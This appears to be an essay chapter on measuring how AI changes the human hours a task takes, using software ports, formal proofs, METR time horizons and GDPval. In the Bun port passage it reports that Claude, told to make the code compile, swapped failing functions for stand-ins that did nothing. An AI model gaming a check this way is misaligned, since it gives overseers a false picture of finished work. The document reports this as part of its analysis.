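For most tasks, nobody has ten years of data on results. An easier method is to set a minimum standard, such as the permitted defect rate in the pencil specification, and count all the hours it takes to meet it. This includes hours spent on failed attempts. If a draft takes 3 hours and a reviewer rejects one in four, which the firm discards, each accepted draft takes an average of 3/0.75 = 4 hours, plus the reviewer's time.

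Under a minimum standard, an excellent translation counts the same as one that barely passes, so if people use AI to do better work in the same time, the record shows no progress. If reviewers become stricter, hours rise because the standard has moved, even if the work hasn't become harder. Researchers could test for this by mixing old translations in with new ones, without telling the reviewers which are which.

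People also learn what a reviewer looks for. A reviewer who checks that a report has references may pass one whose references don't support its claims. This is a particular risk with AI, which can produce fluent, well-formatted text whether or not the content is right. The ideal check would test whether the report serves its purpose, but that can take longer than writing the report.

### Hours that move to someone else

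When a report passes the check with errors in it, someone else may have to correct them. *Displaced hours* are the extra hours that a change in how one person does a task causes for other people. Suppose an analyst used to spend ten hours on a report and now spends four with AI. The readers spend two hours more than before on correcting mistakes. The saving is

(10 − 4) − 2 = 4 hours

The analyst's own timesheet shows a saving of six.

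Only the additional time readers spend on corrections counts as displaced. If they already spent an hour fixing the old reports and now spend three, the displaced time is two hours. The total also depends on the number of readers. In the example, the two hours come from twelve people who each lose ten minutes. If 36 readers each lose ten minutes, the displaced time is six hours and there is no saving.

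A study that times only the person doing the task, such as *Joules-to-GDP*, leaves out any work the recipient has to do afterward. Following every document through an organization would be too expensive, but a researcher could ask the recipients of a few dozen reports, some written with AI and some without, to record how long they spend on questions and corrections. This method would still miss mistakes that nobody notices, which may lead to bad decisions instead of extra work.

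Better work can also save time for people other than the workers. Before surgeons implanted artificial lenses, many cataract patients had to insert, remove and clean contact lenses, and in the early postwar years they spent about a week in bed after surgery. Patients now avoid both, but a hospital's records of staff time wouldn't include the hours they save. Shorter hospital stays can also take up other people's time if relatives take over some of the nursing.

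### New goods and old specifications

A new product has no earlier hours to compare it with. At the teaching hospital, balloon pumps that temporarily help the heart made up none of the spending on heart attacks in 1987 and almost 1 percent in 1994. Cutler and colleagues added such items to the index once they appeared, without adjusting for any improvement in care.

When a task is defined by its result, its record can include new methods. A record of hours per heart attack patient can include the balloon pump, just as a record based on lumens could include the electric lamp. But this doesn't help if the result itself is new. Suppose a company uses AI to write summaries of 10,000 customer calls a month. At 15 minutes each, clerks would have needed 2,500 hours a month, but the company never paid anyone to write them and wouldn't have. Reporting 2,500 hours saved would greatly exaggerate the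 gain. It is more accurate to start the record in the first year of the summaries and say that no earlier figure exists.

The first figures may be a poor starting point, however. In 1984, only about 1 percent of older heart attack patients received angioplasty, in which doctors open an artery with a small balloon. Medicare paid an average of $26,661 for the care of those who did. By 1994 it paid $19,309, partly because officials had at first thought the procedure was more expensive than it was. Early records of hours can be just as unrepresentative if they come from people who are still learning a new method.

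Keeping an old specification causes the opposite problem, because it eventually describes something people no longer want. When Shapiro and colleagues wrote, the Bureau of Labor Statistics had begun repricing each item on a chosen hospital bill every month. Many cataract operations no longer needed stitches, but the agency would have kept pricing the suture unless someone adjusted the bill. A task record could likewise keep timing cataract surgery with a three-night stay. Hospitals that still did this would be hard to find and would probably have unusual patients.

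How often an index is updated can change the result considerably. At the teaching hospital, the price of a room rose 60 percent between 1983 and 1994, while the average heart attack patient's stay became 36 percent shorter. The room charge per patient therefore rose only about 2 percent. An index based on the services the average patient received at the start rose 2.8 percent a year faster than general inflation. When Cutler and colleagues updated the services every five years, the difference was 2.1 percent a year, and with annual updates it was 0.7 percent.

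Frequent updates keep a specification relevant, but with each change, researchers risk mistaking a different product for faster work. They can guard against this by timing the old and new versions in the same year. If the old version of a report takes 6 hours and the new one takes 5, the one-hour difference comes from the change in specification, and researchers can exclude it from the trend. They need to time both versions while people still produce the old one, and they have to judge separately whether the new one is better.

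## Can software and other one-off outputs be measured in hours?

Unlike a pencil factory, which has to make every pencil, a software company writes a program once and copies it at almost no cost. Bun, a free toolkit for running and building JavaScript programs, has over 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, estimates in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) that moving it by hand to another programming language would have taken three engineers about a year, or roughly 6,000 hours. Spread over one month's downloads, that is about one second per copy. If downloads doubled, the time per copy would halve even if nobody programmed any faster.

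Counting hours per program instead of per copy solves that problem, but no two programs are the same. A firm that bought a payroll system last year won't order an identical one this year. Customers also change their minds during the work, so the finished program often differs from the one they ordered. Programmers then keep working on it for years after its release, fixing faults and adapting it to new devices and laws. Task hours include repair, but a record that ends on release day leaves most of it out, so a company could lower its recorded hours by releasing a program too early.

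### Lines, functions and merged changes

The simplest unit of software is the line of code, but the number of lines a program takes depends on the programmer and the language. Two programmers can solve the same problem in 50 lines or in 200, and the shorter version is often better. The program Bun took 535,496 lines in the language Zig and takes about 780,000 in Rust, so by this measure output grew by 46 percent, though the first figure leaves out comments and the second may not.

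AI makes lines of code a worse unit because it can write them so quickly. At its peak during the rewrite, Anthropic's model Claude wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, and by Sumner's account none of the code worked at that stage. Some managers still set targets in lines. A Microsoft job ad that van Deursen quotes in *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer* states the goal as "1 engineer, 1 month, 1 million lines of code". Van Deursen admires the ambition but thinks it dangerously naive to suggest that a few engineers can modernize such large programs in months.

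Function points, which Allan Albrecht of IBM introduced in 1979, measure what a program does for its users. An analyst lists the ways data enters and leaves the program and the sets of data it uses, rates each as low, average or high in complexity, and looks up its points in a standard table. Here is a count for an invented program that handles a pencil factory's orders:

| Function | Type | Complexity | Points |
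|---|---|---|---:|
| Enter an order | Input | Average | 4 |
| Change a customer's address | Input | Low | 3 |
| Print an invoice with totals | Output | Average | 5 |
| Look up an order | Inquiry | Low | 3 |
| Order records | Internal data | Low | 7 |
| Customer records | Internal data | Low | 7 |
| Price list kept by another program | External data | Low | 5 |
| **Total** | | | **34** |

If the program took 340 hours, each function point took 10. The count is the same in any programming language, and padding the code doesn't raise it. But it leaves out work that users can't see. Moving Bun to Rust added no function points, and making the order program twice as fast or much more secure wouldn't add any either. AI also makes it easy to add screens and reports that nobody needs, and each one raises the count.

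Effort models convert a program's size into an estimate of working time. The best known is COCOMO, the Constructive Cost Model, which the American engineer Barry Boehm published in 1981 after studying 63 projects. Its basic version is

E = a × Sᵇ

where E is effort in person-months of 152 hours and S is size in thousands of lines. For a small team doing familiar work, a is 2.4 and b is 1.05, so doubling the size slightly more than doubles the effort. A later version, COCOMO II, multiplies the result by factors for such things as the programmers' skill and the reliability the customer needs.

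For Bun, the basic formula gives 147 person-years for the Zig version and 218 for the Rust version. These estimates are for writing the program from scratch, so they don't contradict Sumner's three person-years for moving it to a new language. But they differ by 71 person-years for two versions of the same program. A company that calculated AI's savings by subtracting the hours worked from a COCOMO estimate would add those 71 person-years to its savings just because the code was longer. Researchers could refit the formula to new projects every year and treat a fall in the coefficient a as a sign of progress, but that works only if a thousand lines of code keep representing the same amount of software.

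Many companies count merged changes instead. A programmer proposes a set of edits, colleagues or automatic tests check it, and someone merges it into the main program. Teams decide how large each change is. Sumner merged all of the new Bun in one change, while GitHub split a rewrite of similar size into 128, according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026). Each fix also counts as a change, so a team whose AI quickly writes faulty code and then repairs it could look very productive.

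### Deflating software that nobody sells twice

Statisticians also have to measure the quantity of software, because the national accounts treat it as an investment. The Bureau of Economic Analysis distinguishes packaged software, which companies sell in many copies, from custom software, which a supplier writes for one customer, and own-account software, which an organization's staff write for its own use. Statisticians can follow the prices of packaged software from year to year, but own-account software has no price, so the bureau values it at the cost of making it, which is mostly pay.

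When the bureau began counting software as investment in 1999, it deflated own-account software with an index of input costs, chiefly the pay of programmers and systems analysts. For custom software, it used a weighted average of that index (three quarters) and the price index for packaged software (one quarter). The bureau has since revised its software indexes, but it still relies heavily on input costs because a program written only once has no second price to compare with the first.

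Suppose a bank's programmers work the same hours as last year, their pay rises 4 percent, and AI lets them write 20 percent more software per hour. Spending on the software and the input-cost index both rise 4 percent, so the accounts show no increase in output. But the cost of a given program has fallen 13 percent (1.04/1.20 ≈ 0.87). An input-cost index rests on the assumption that a given program always takes the same number of hours, which a record of task hours would test.

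Mixing in the price of packaged software corrects only part of the error. If that price fell by the full 13 percent, the index with the 1999 weights would change by

0.75 × 4% + 0.25 × (−13.3%) ≈ −0.3%

and the accounts would show about 4 percent more software instead of 20. If packaged software didn't become cheaper, perhaps because its makers kept the savings as profit, the accounts would show even less. Some of the missing gain still reaches the productivity figures if the bank's new programs let its clerks handle more loans.

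### The port of Bun

Since no unit of software works well, the best alternative is to hold one program fixed. Programmers come close to this when they port a program, which means rewriting it in another language while preserving what it does. Sumner ported Bun to Rust in May 2026, mainly because Rust prevents many of the memory errors that had caused crashes. He kept the architecture and features the same. Bun's tests were already in a third language, TypeScript, so they could check both versions. On one Linux system, the test suite had 60,624 tests with about 1.4 million checks. Sumner merged the port once every test passed on every platform, without skipping or deleting any.

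Sumner first spent about three hours working out with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, then tried the method on three files. Up to 64 copies of Claude then worked through all 1,448 files. One copy wrote the code, two looked for mistakes, and another applied the fixes. The first complete draft had about 16,000 compiler errors. When Sumner told Claude to get the code to compile, Claude replaced some of the failing functions with stand-ins that compiled but did nothing, so he had to change the instructions. The port took 11 days from start to merge.

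Sumner doesn't report his working hours, but he supervised the process for most of the 11 days, which contain only 264 hours. If three engineers would have needed 6,000 hours, labor time fell about 23-fold or more. The 6,000 hours is the weak part of this calculation because it is a guess. Sumner knows Bun better than anyone, but he published the estimate after the port had succeeded, and he works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude. Researchers can time developers on short tasks with and without AI, but nobody will pay a control group to port Bun by hand. Timing engineers on a random sample of the files would be cheaper, but it would miss the work of getting the files to run together, which took most of the 11 days.

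The hours also depend on when the task is considered finished. By early July, Bun's developers had fixed 19 faults that the port had introduced and had gone through 11 rounds of AI security review. One of the faults showed that a port can pass the tests without matching the old version's capacity. The old version could store 8.4 million file names, while the port stopped at 270,272, which some real projects exceeded. Still, the port was good enough for real use within weeks. Sumner reports that Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code has used it since June, and Willison (2026) found signs of the new version in his own copy.

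The AI would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. If an engineer's time costs $100 an hour, that equals another 1,650 hours of work, and the cost saving is closer to threefold. Task hours exclude this expense because no engineer worked those hours.

### GitHub's moving target

GitHub, Microsoft's code-sharing site, took about 14.5 weeks to port the software that runs its Copilot assistant from TypeScript to more than 800,000 lines of Rust. Stephen Toub, the Microsoft engineer who led the port, estimated that the AI cost about $120,000 and that he spent roughly three weeks on it himself, according to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026). The port took nine times as long as Bun's in calendar time, but three working weeks come to about 120 hours, which may be no more than Sumner spent. Calendar time is a poor substitute for hours when agents do most of the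 work and the engineer supervising them has other duties.

Toub's three weeks also leave out his teammates' hours, which would have to go into the record. In *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, Jovanović (2026) corrects GitHub's publicity, which credited "just one engineer", by noting that teammates reviewed the work and built the connections that let other programs use the new software. Jovanović also notes that no human read all 800,000 lines, so the drop in hours partly reflects less human checking. Less checking saves labor without lowering quality only if automatic tests catch the mistakes human reviewers would have caught.

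The human baseline is again a guess, and a vaguer one than Sumner's. *Making the migration affordable* (Downie, 2026) quotes Toub's estimate that a whole team would have needed a year or two. He doesn't give the size of the team, so the estimate can't be converted into hours. Toub also mentions that the rest of the team greatly expanded what the software could do during the port. The port had to match a program that was still changing, which makes the achievement more impressive but the measurement less exact, because GitHub kept shipping new versions, 135 of them by the count in Engineer's Codex.

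Such a project would be recorded strangely in the national accounts. If five engineers had instead written the program over 18 months at $250,000 a year each, it would have counted as $1.9 million of own-account software. With AI, it would count as about $134,000, which covers three weeks of one engineer's time and the AI bill. After deflation by input costs, the accounts would show one fourteenth as much software for the same program.

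However, without AI there would probably have been no port. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) says in its summary that a rewrite this size wasn't affordable before agents, and Sumner likewise writes that his team would never have ported Bun by hand. As with the summaries of customer calls, nobody was going to work the thousands of hours "saved". Those hours are useful for comparing two ways of doing the same job, but they don't belong in a national total of saved labor.

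Other quick rewrites have had equally clear targets. sysdesign-wiki's *AI-assisted codebase rewrite* describes one engineer who spent about a week and $1,100 replacing the web framework Next.js, whose extensive documentation defined what the replacement had to do. The replacement covered 94 percent of the original's programming interface, so it would count as unfinished in a strict record. *A line-by-line translation of the OCaml runtime from C to Rust* describes a port that passes the original project's unmodified tests.

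In each case the old program or its documentation shows most of what the new one should do. Engineer's Codex says rewrites suit AI agents for this reason, but warns that agents tend to miss undocumented behavior. With new software, someone still has to decide which features it needs and how the screens should look, often by trying several versions. A record of ports alone would therefore probably show hours falling faster than they do in software as a whole.

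### Proofs and the seL4 kernel

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program has a certain property for every permitted input, whereas a test tries only some inputs. A small program called a proof checker examines each step. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, considers writing such proofs one of the best uses of language models, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model then has to try again. Since the checker either accepts or rejects a finished proof, a reviewer doesn't have to judge how its quality compares with last year's.

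The usual human baseline for formal verification is seL4, an operating system's kernel, or core. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that verifying its 8,700 lines of code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. At 2,000 hours a year, that is more than four and a half hours per line of code. The figure comes from a real project, but seL4 was also a research project. According to its team, about 9 of the 20 person-years went into general tools and methods, and verifying a similar kernel would have taken about 6 person-years. The lower number is the better baseline for repeated work.

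Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. This result isn't directly comparable with the 20 person-years for the seL4 kernel, because the two projects proved different things. The seL4 proof shows that the code does exactly what its specification requires. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude's proofs show that programs finish without crashes, memory errors or failed internal checks. A program that always gave the wrong answer could still meet that standard. The proofs cover 239 starting points for tests, inputs under 64 megabytes, and a simplified model of the computer.

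The specifications also took much less work to write. According to *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), from the Russian news site OpenNET, Anthropic automatically converted developers' existing fuzz tests, which feed a program large amounts of unusual input to see whether it fails, into formal statements. The seL4 team spent years writing its specification, so part of the difference in hours comes from having an easier statement to write. OpenNET also mentions that Claude proved that the Linux kernel's code for a common compression format follows the published standard. That result would be a fairer comparison with seL4, though it is still a much smaller task than verifying a whole kernel.

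These proofs also show that line counts are a poor measure. OpenNET puts their length at about 180 million lines, while *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) puts it at a billion. Even the lower figure is 900 times the length of the seL4 proof, which established a much stronger property of its program.

A proof checker doesn't check whether a formal statement means what people intended. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes an example in which researchers asked an AI system to translate a deliberately false step into formal language: if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. (The right answer is 9 × 5 = 45.) The system defined x as a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false step became provable. In another study the paper cites, 89.5 percent of an AI system's formal statements compiled, but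 only 60.5 percent meant the same as the original. The task hours should therefore include the time people spend checking the statement. As proofs take less labor, this checking may soon make up most of the remaining hours.

### From translation to care

The same two questions apply to other one-off work: how completely can someone specify the result in advance, and how can someone else check it afterward? The table lists outputs from most to least suited to a record of hours.

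| Output | Specification | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of a given statement | Exact | Proof checker |
| Port of a program | The old program | Automatic tests |
| Translation | The original text | Bilingual reviewer |
| Standard legal document | The client's facts and a list of terms | Another lawyer, sometimes a court years later |
| New software | Partial, and likely to change | Tests, then months of use |
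| Original research | A question at best | Proof, replication or later use |
| Care | Routine steps only | The person's health and experience |

Translation is fairly easy to track because a translator can't inflate the number of words in the original the way a programmer can inflate lines of code. Every year, researchers could time translators on a contract or a patient leaflet of a set length. They would need new texts of similar difficulty each time, since an AI system may have been trained on the old ones and their translations. Reviewers would probably agree more often on whether a dosage is correct than on whether a poem reads well.

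Some legal tasks can also be held constant and timed. A researcher could give lawyers a contract with ten planted errors and record how long they take to find at least nine. A lawsuit is much harder to hold constant because the other side responds. If AI lets both sides write twice as many motions in the same time, neither side's hours fall, and the judge has more to read. Hours per motion would fall by half, but hours per resolved case might stay the same or even rise.

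Research varies more than the other outputs. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* that Claude took 11 days to put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check, which people had expected to take years. This is close to a software port, with the written proof as the specification and the expected time as the human baseline. A new theorem is just as easy to check, but there are no earlier hours to compare with, and the hours spent on failed attempts also count. If ten teams each spend 500 hours on a problem and one solves it, the solution took 5,000 hours. Once solved, the problem can't be timed again, so researchers have to time work on other problems the next year. If those are harder, hours per discovery could rise even as AI gets better at research.

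Experiments are harder to check than theorems, and some take a fixed amount of time. AI may help a team design a drug trial in a week, but the team still has to wait five years to find out whether the patients survive that long. A record could track the hours spent on a routine part of the work, such as preparing a trial's paperwork, as long as nobody mistakes those hours for the time needed to discover a drug.

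In care, the hours are often part of what people want. A nurse who writes up a visit in 5 minutes instead of 20 has saved time, provided the notes are as good. But cutting an hour with a lonely patient to 15 minutes means giving less care, and it isn't a productivity gain however the visit is specified. Even washing and dressing someone can take longer when the carer lets them do part of it themselves, which may help them stay independent. A record for care should time note-writing and scheduling, and treat fewer hours with patients as a change in the service.

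## How are the time and cost of AI doing a task alone measured?

Most tests of an AI system working alone record how often it succeeds, and sometimes how long it runs and what it costs, but not the hours people spend on instructions, checking and rework. Researchers relate these results to human working time in several ways, and the best-known method comes from the research group METR.

### METR's time horizon

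The *time horizon* is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes with a stated success rate, usually 50 percent. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They collected 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, picking the shell script out of four file names, takes a person about three seconds. Another takes eight hours and requires a 30-fold speedup of a program that tests trading strategies.

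The researchers next timed professionals with about five years of experience on average, who made more than 800 attempts at the tasks, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded. The researchers had to estimate the length of 21 tasks themselves.

Then each AI model attempted each task about eight times, and a program scored every attempt as a success or a failure. For each model, Kwa and colleagues fitted the curve

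p = σ(β(ln h − ln t)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here p is the chance of success, t is how long the task takes people, β sets how steeply p falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero, so p is 50 percent.

OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a 50 percent time horizon of about 110 minutes. Horizons at an 80 percent success rate were four to six times shorter. If β is 0.86, the 80 percent horizon is a fifth of the 50 percent horizon, and the curve gives o3 an 80 percent chance of completing a 22-minute task, a 50 percent chance for a 110-minute task and a 34 percent chance for a four-hour task.

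The horizon measures how hard a task is by how long it takes people. It is often mistaken for the time an AI system can work without help. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR doesn't publish the agents' running times because these depend heavily on the company hosting the model and on the software around it.

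GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of 2 seconds. From then until early 2025, the horizon of the best models doubled about every 207 days, or seven months. Extending that trend, Kwa and colleagues expected the horizon to pass a working month of 167 hours between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

### Why the newest horizons are uncertain

Progress since then has been faster. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, recalls that in January she expected the best horizon at the end of the year to be about 24 hours. The longest horizon then was about five hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, reached about 12 hours. The longest horizon thus rose from 110 minutes to about 12 hours in ten months, a doubling time of a little under four months, although METR changed its set of tasks in between.

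Cotra doesn't take the 12-hour estimate literally, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. To locate the 50 percent point, researchers need plenty of tasks that a model fails about half the time. If the model passes nearly all the tasks, very different curves fit the results about equally well. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR also quotes the UK's AI Security Institute as finding that, without a cap on how much text a model could process, success rates were too high to calculate a horizon at all.

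The human times are also least reliable for the longest tasks. When METR expanded its task set in January 2026, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and the rest had estimated times. Choices in the analysis also matter more for long tasks. In March 2026, METR reported that correcting one modelling mistake cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent, with a smaller effect on earlier models.

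In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but the horizons changed much more. Accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47 percent. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. So the speed of progress is better established than the horizons, unless METR's human testers were stronger on the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler couldn't check.

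The same proportional increase in an AI's time horizon can be harder to achieve at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a more flexible curve to results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take people 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

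METR updated its tests in November 2026, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present the results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models are weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding. In one test, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful.

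Horizons also vary widely between kinds of work. In January 2026, METR reported that they were fairly similar for mathematics and software but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks where a model operates a computer by looking at the screen. It also noted that in OpenAI's tests on freelance programming jobs, a job's price did not correlate with how often a model succeeded. The method relies on tasks that take people longer also being harder for AI. Longer jobs should generally cost more, so this link may not hold for every set of tasks.

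### A fixed success rate or a fixed task

The time horizon tracks the length of tasks that a model can complete with a 50 percent success rate, while the pencil proposal tracks the fall in human hours needed for a fixed task. Growth in a model's horizon from one hour to sixteen doesn't show how much human work a one-hour task still takes.

METR's curve can help with that if we fix the task and track how the success rate changes. With β at 0.86 as before, a model's chance of completing a one-hour task rises from 50 to 92 percent as its horizon grows from 1 hour to 16. Suppose someone spends 15 minutes checking each result, always notices a failure, and then does the failed task by hand. The expected human time is 15 + 0.50 × 60 = 45 minutes at the 1-hour horizon and 15 + 0.08 × 60, or about 20 minutes, at the 16-hour horizon. At a 256-hour horizon, success reaches 99 percent and human time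 falls to about 15.5 minutes.

These two advances would be equally large on METR's chart. For the one-hour task, the first saves 25 minutes and the second saves less than 5, because nearly all the remaining time is spent on checking. The second advance matters mostly for longer tasks, which a record of one-hour tasks leaves out.

The human times in METR's data can be too long to use as baselines for task hours. Kwa and colleagues had different people fix issues in METR's own software and found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. The AI results matched what the contractors' times predicted. METR therefore describes a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. If a firm's experienced staff need 20 minutes for such a task, subtracting AI-related hours from the two hours would greatly exaggerate the saving.

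METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, with clear instructions and results that a program can score. Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, though their performance on messier and tidier tasks improved at a similar rate. METR later found that models did substantially worse when people judged the whole result than when it was scored automatically.

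### GDPval, with review and rework

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of work and relies on people to judge the results. Its 1,320 tasks, which include making spreadsheets, slide decks and engineering designs, came from professionals in 44 occupations who averaged 14 years of experience. These professionals reported how long each task takes in real life, and other experts reviewed those times.

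For 220 of the tasks, professionals from the same occupation compared finished work without being told whether a person or an AI system had produced it, though they could sometimes guess from the style. A comparison took over an hour on average, and two experts agreed 71 percent of the time. Of the seven models, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, matching or beating the human expert on 47.6 percent of the tasks.

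Patwardhan and colleagues then estimated how long the work would take if an expert tried the AI first. Let H be the expert's time for the task, M the model's running time, R the time an expert needs to review its work, and w the share of tasks on which the model wins. If the expert tries the model once and redoes the task whenever the model's work isn't good enough, the expected time is

T₁ = M + R + (1 − w)H

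On average, H was 404 minutes and R was 109. OpenAI's GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes and had a win rate of 39 percent, so the average total time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. This is only 1.12 times as fast as the expert working alone, although the model alone was 90 times as fast.

The expert can also ask the model to try again. If each attempt has the same chance of success and the expert keeps retrying until one succeeds, the expected time is (M + R)/w, or about 291 minutes for GPT-5.

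| Model | Win rate | Speedup from model's running time alone | Speedup with one try, review and rework | Speedup with repeated tries |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 | 1.12 | 1.39 |

A figure below 1 means that using the model costs the expert more time than it saves. With one try, the expert saves time only if wH is greater than M + R, which here takes a win rate of about 28 percent. The slowest model in the table saves the most time because it wins most often. For task hours, we would leave out the model's 4.5 minutes unless the expert sits and waits, though leaving them out hardly changes the result. Even if a model always won, the expert would still spend 109 minutes on review, so the work could be at most 3.7 times as fast unless review became quicker.

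The formula sets a strict standard for the model by assuming that the expert starts over whenever the model's work isn't better than a professional's. When other experts looked at a sample of GPT-5's losses, they most often rated the work acceptable but subpar, and rated only about 29 percent as bad or catastrophic. If the expert redid only the bad or catastrophic work and accepted the rest, the expected human time would fall to roughly 109 + 0.61 × 0.29 × 404, or 180 minutes, half of what the formula gives. The accepted work would be somewhat worse than the expert's own, so this isn't quite the same fixed task.

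The review time may also be too high, because it comes from graders ranking two or more versions of an unfamiliar task, which takes longer than checking one. But the calculation leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, which were about 3 percent of the losses.

The formula for repeated tries assumes that one failure doesn't make the next more likely, which seems wrong given METR's data. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. Trying again wastes time on the tasks a model always fails. But Patwardhan and colleagues note that the formula also ignores that a person would learn from each failure, improve the instructions and review faster.

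GDPval's tasks come with everything needed to do them, and the model gets one chance to respond. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42 percent of their length, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context. Clerks and engineers often get instructions no better than the shortened ones. Win rates were highest on tasks of up to two hours and fell steadily as tasks got longer. Other tests, such as the Remote Labor Index, compare AI systems with experts on longer projects.

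### The same tasks with 2026 models

*Joules-to-GDP* uses the 220 public GDPval tasks with newer models and adds a second group of experts, who worked with Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.7. After weighting for the size of each occupation and sector, it estimates that experts with AI took about 23 percent less time than experts without it. Each group was made up of different people, which may account for some of the difference. The study also had an AI system work alone.

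That system was GLM 5.2, a model that anyone can download. It took an average of 22.7 minutes and cost an average of $1.92 per task, including failures. The rate at which it matched or beat the unaided expert ranged from 28 percent in healthcare to 96 percent in personal care and recreation. Another AI model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, judged the comparisons and agreed with human experts on 23 of the 32 they checked.

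Counting only its successes, GLM 5.2 saved an average of 1.64 hours (98 minutes) of expert time per task, before subtracting any time for reviewing the output. GDPval's reviews took 109 minutes on average, so checking every result that slowly would more than cancel the saving. The two averages are weighted differently, and 109 minutes is probably too long for a routine check, but review time is clearly too large to ignore.

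AI also saves less time when it is compared with experts who already use AI. GLM 5.2 matched these experts' work only about half as often as it matched unaided experts' work, and their tasks already took less time. Multiplying the study's time saving per unit of energy by the energy used gives a saving of about 35 minutes per task instead of 98. An index that always compares AI with unaided work will keep showing the larger saving, even after most offices have stopped working unaided. Such an index can measure progress since a base year, but it overstates what a firm would gain by switching to full automation today.

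The researchers also ran GLM 5.2 four times on every task and counted the task as a success if any of the four results was good enough. The cost rose from $1.92 to $7.92, while the value of the successful work rose only from $74.19 to $93.42. This suggests that the failures were not mostly bad luck, since three more tries should then have helped more.

### What a success costs

Firms pay for the AI as well as for people's time. In its review of alternative measures, METR treats both people and AI systems as having a curve that shows the score they reach for a given budget. *Cost at a fixed score* is the smallest budget that reaches a chosen score. *Cost per success* is

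cost per success = cost of one attempt / chance that it succeeds

This formula again assumes that every retry has the same chance of succeeding. *Human-relative cost* is what it would cost people to reach a given score divided by what it costs the AI system, so a value of 10 means that the AI costs a tenth as much.

In GDPval, the cost of using AI depends heavily on whether review is included. An attempt by GPT-5 cost about 76 cents, and its win rate was 39 percent, so each success cost $0.76/0.39, or about $1.95. The experts' time was worth $361 per task on average, so the human-relative cost was about 185. Each review cost another $86. Including it raises the cost per success to $86.76/0.39, or about $222, and lowers the human-relative cost to 1.6.

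The AI provider's charges are less than 1 percent of that $222, so making the model free would save the firm very little. Raising the model's win rate or shortening the review would save a lot. As AI gets cheaper, the cost of a finished task may hardly change as long as someone has to check the work.

Cost at a fixed score is the closest equivalent to Nordhaus's price of light, because both hold the service constant while the technology changes. METR quotes research by Hans Gundlach and colleagues that found any given level of AI capability becoming "dramatically cheaper over time", while the best available performance kept getting more expensive. In a recent example, The Decoder reports Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 5 performed similarly to Opus 4.8 with 26 percent fewer computing steps on average.

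In GDPval, an attempt at a task cost about 7 cents with GPT-4o and 76 cents with GPT-5, which won against experts three times as often. AI therefore looks increasingly expensive if one follows the price of the newest model. The price of work as good as GPT-4o's has probably fallen, but few firms would want work that loses to an expert seven times out of eight.

### The expenditure horizon

Many research problems are never finished, because the result can always be improved. For these, METR proposed the *expenditure horizon*, the budget at which an AI system and a person achieve the same improvement. The AI achieves more than the person for the same money below that budget, and less above it. In July 2026, METR tried this measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Contestants cut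 the training time from about 45 minutes to under 2 minutes between May 2024 and April 2026.

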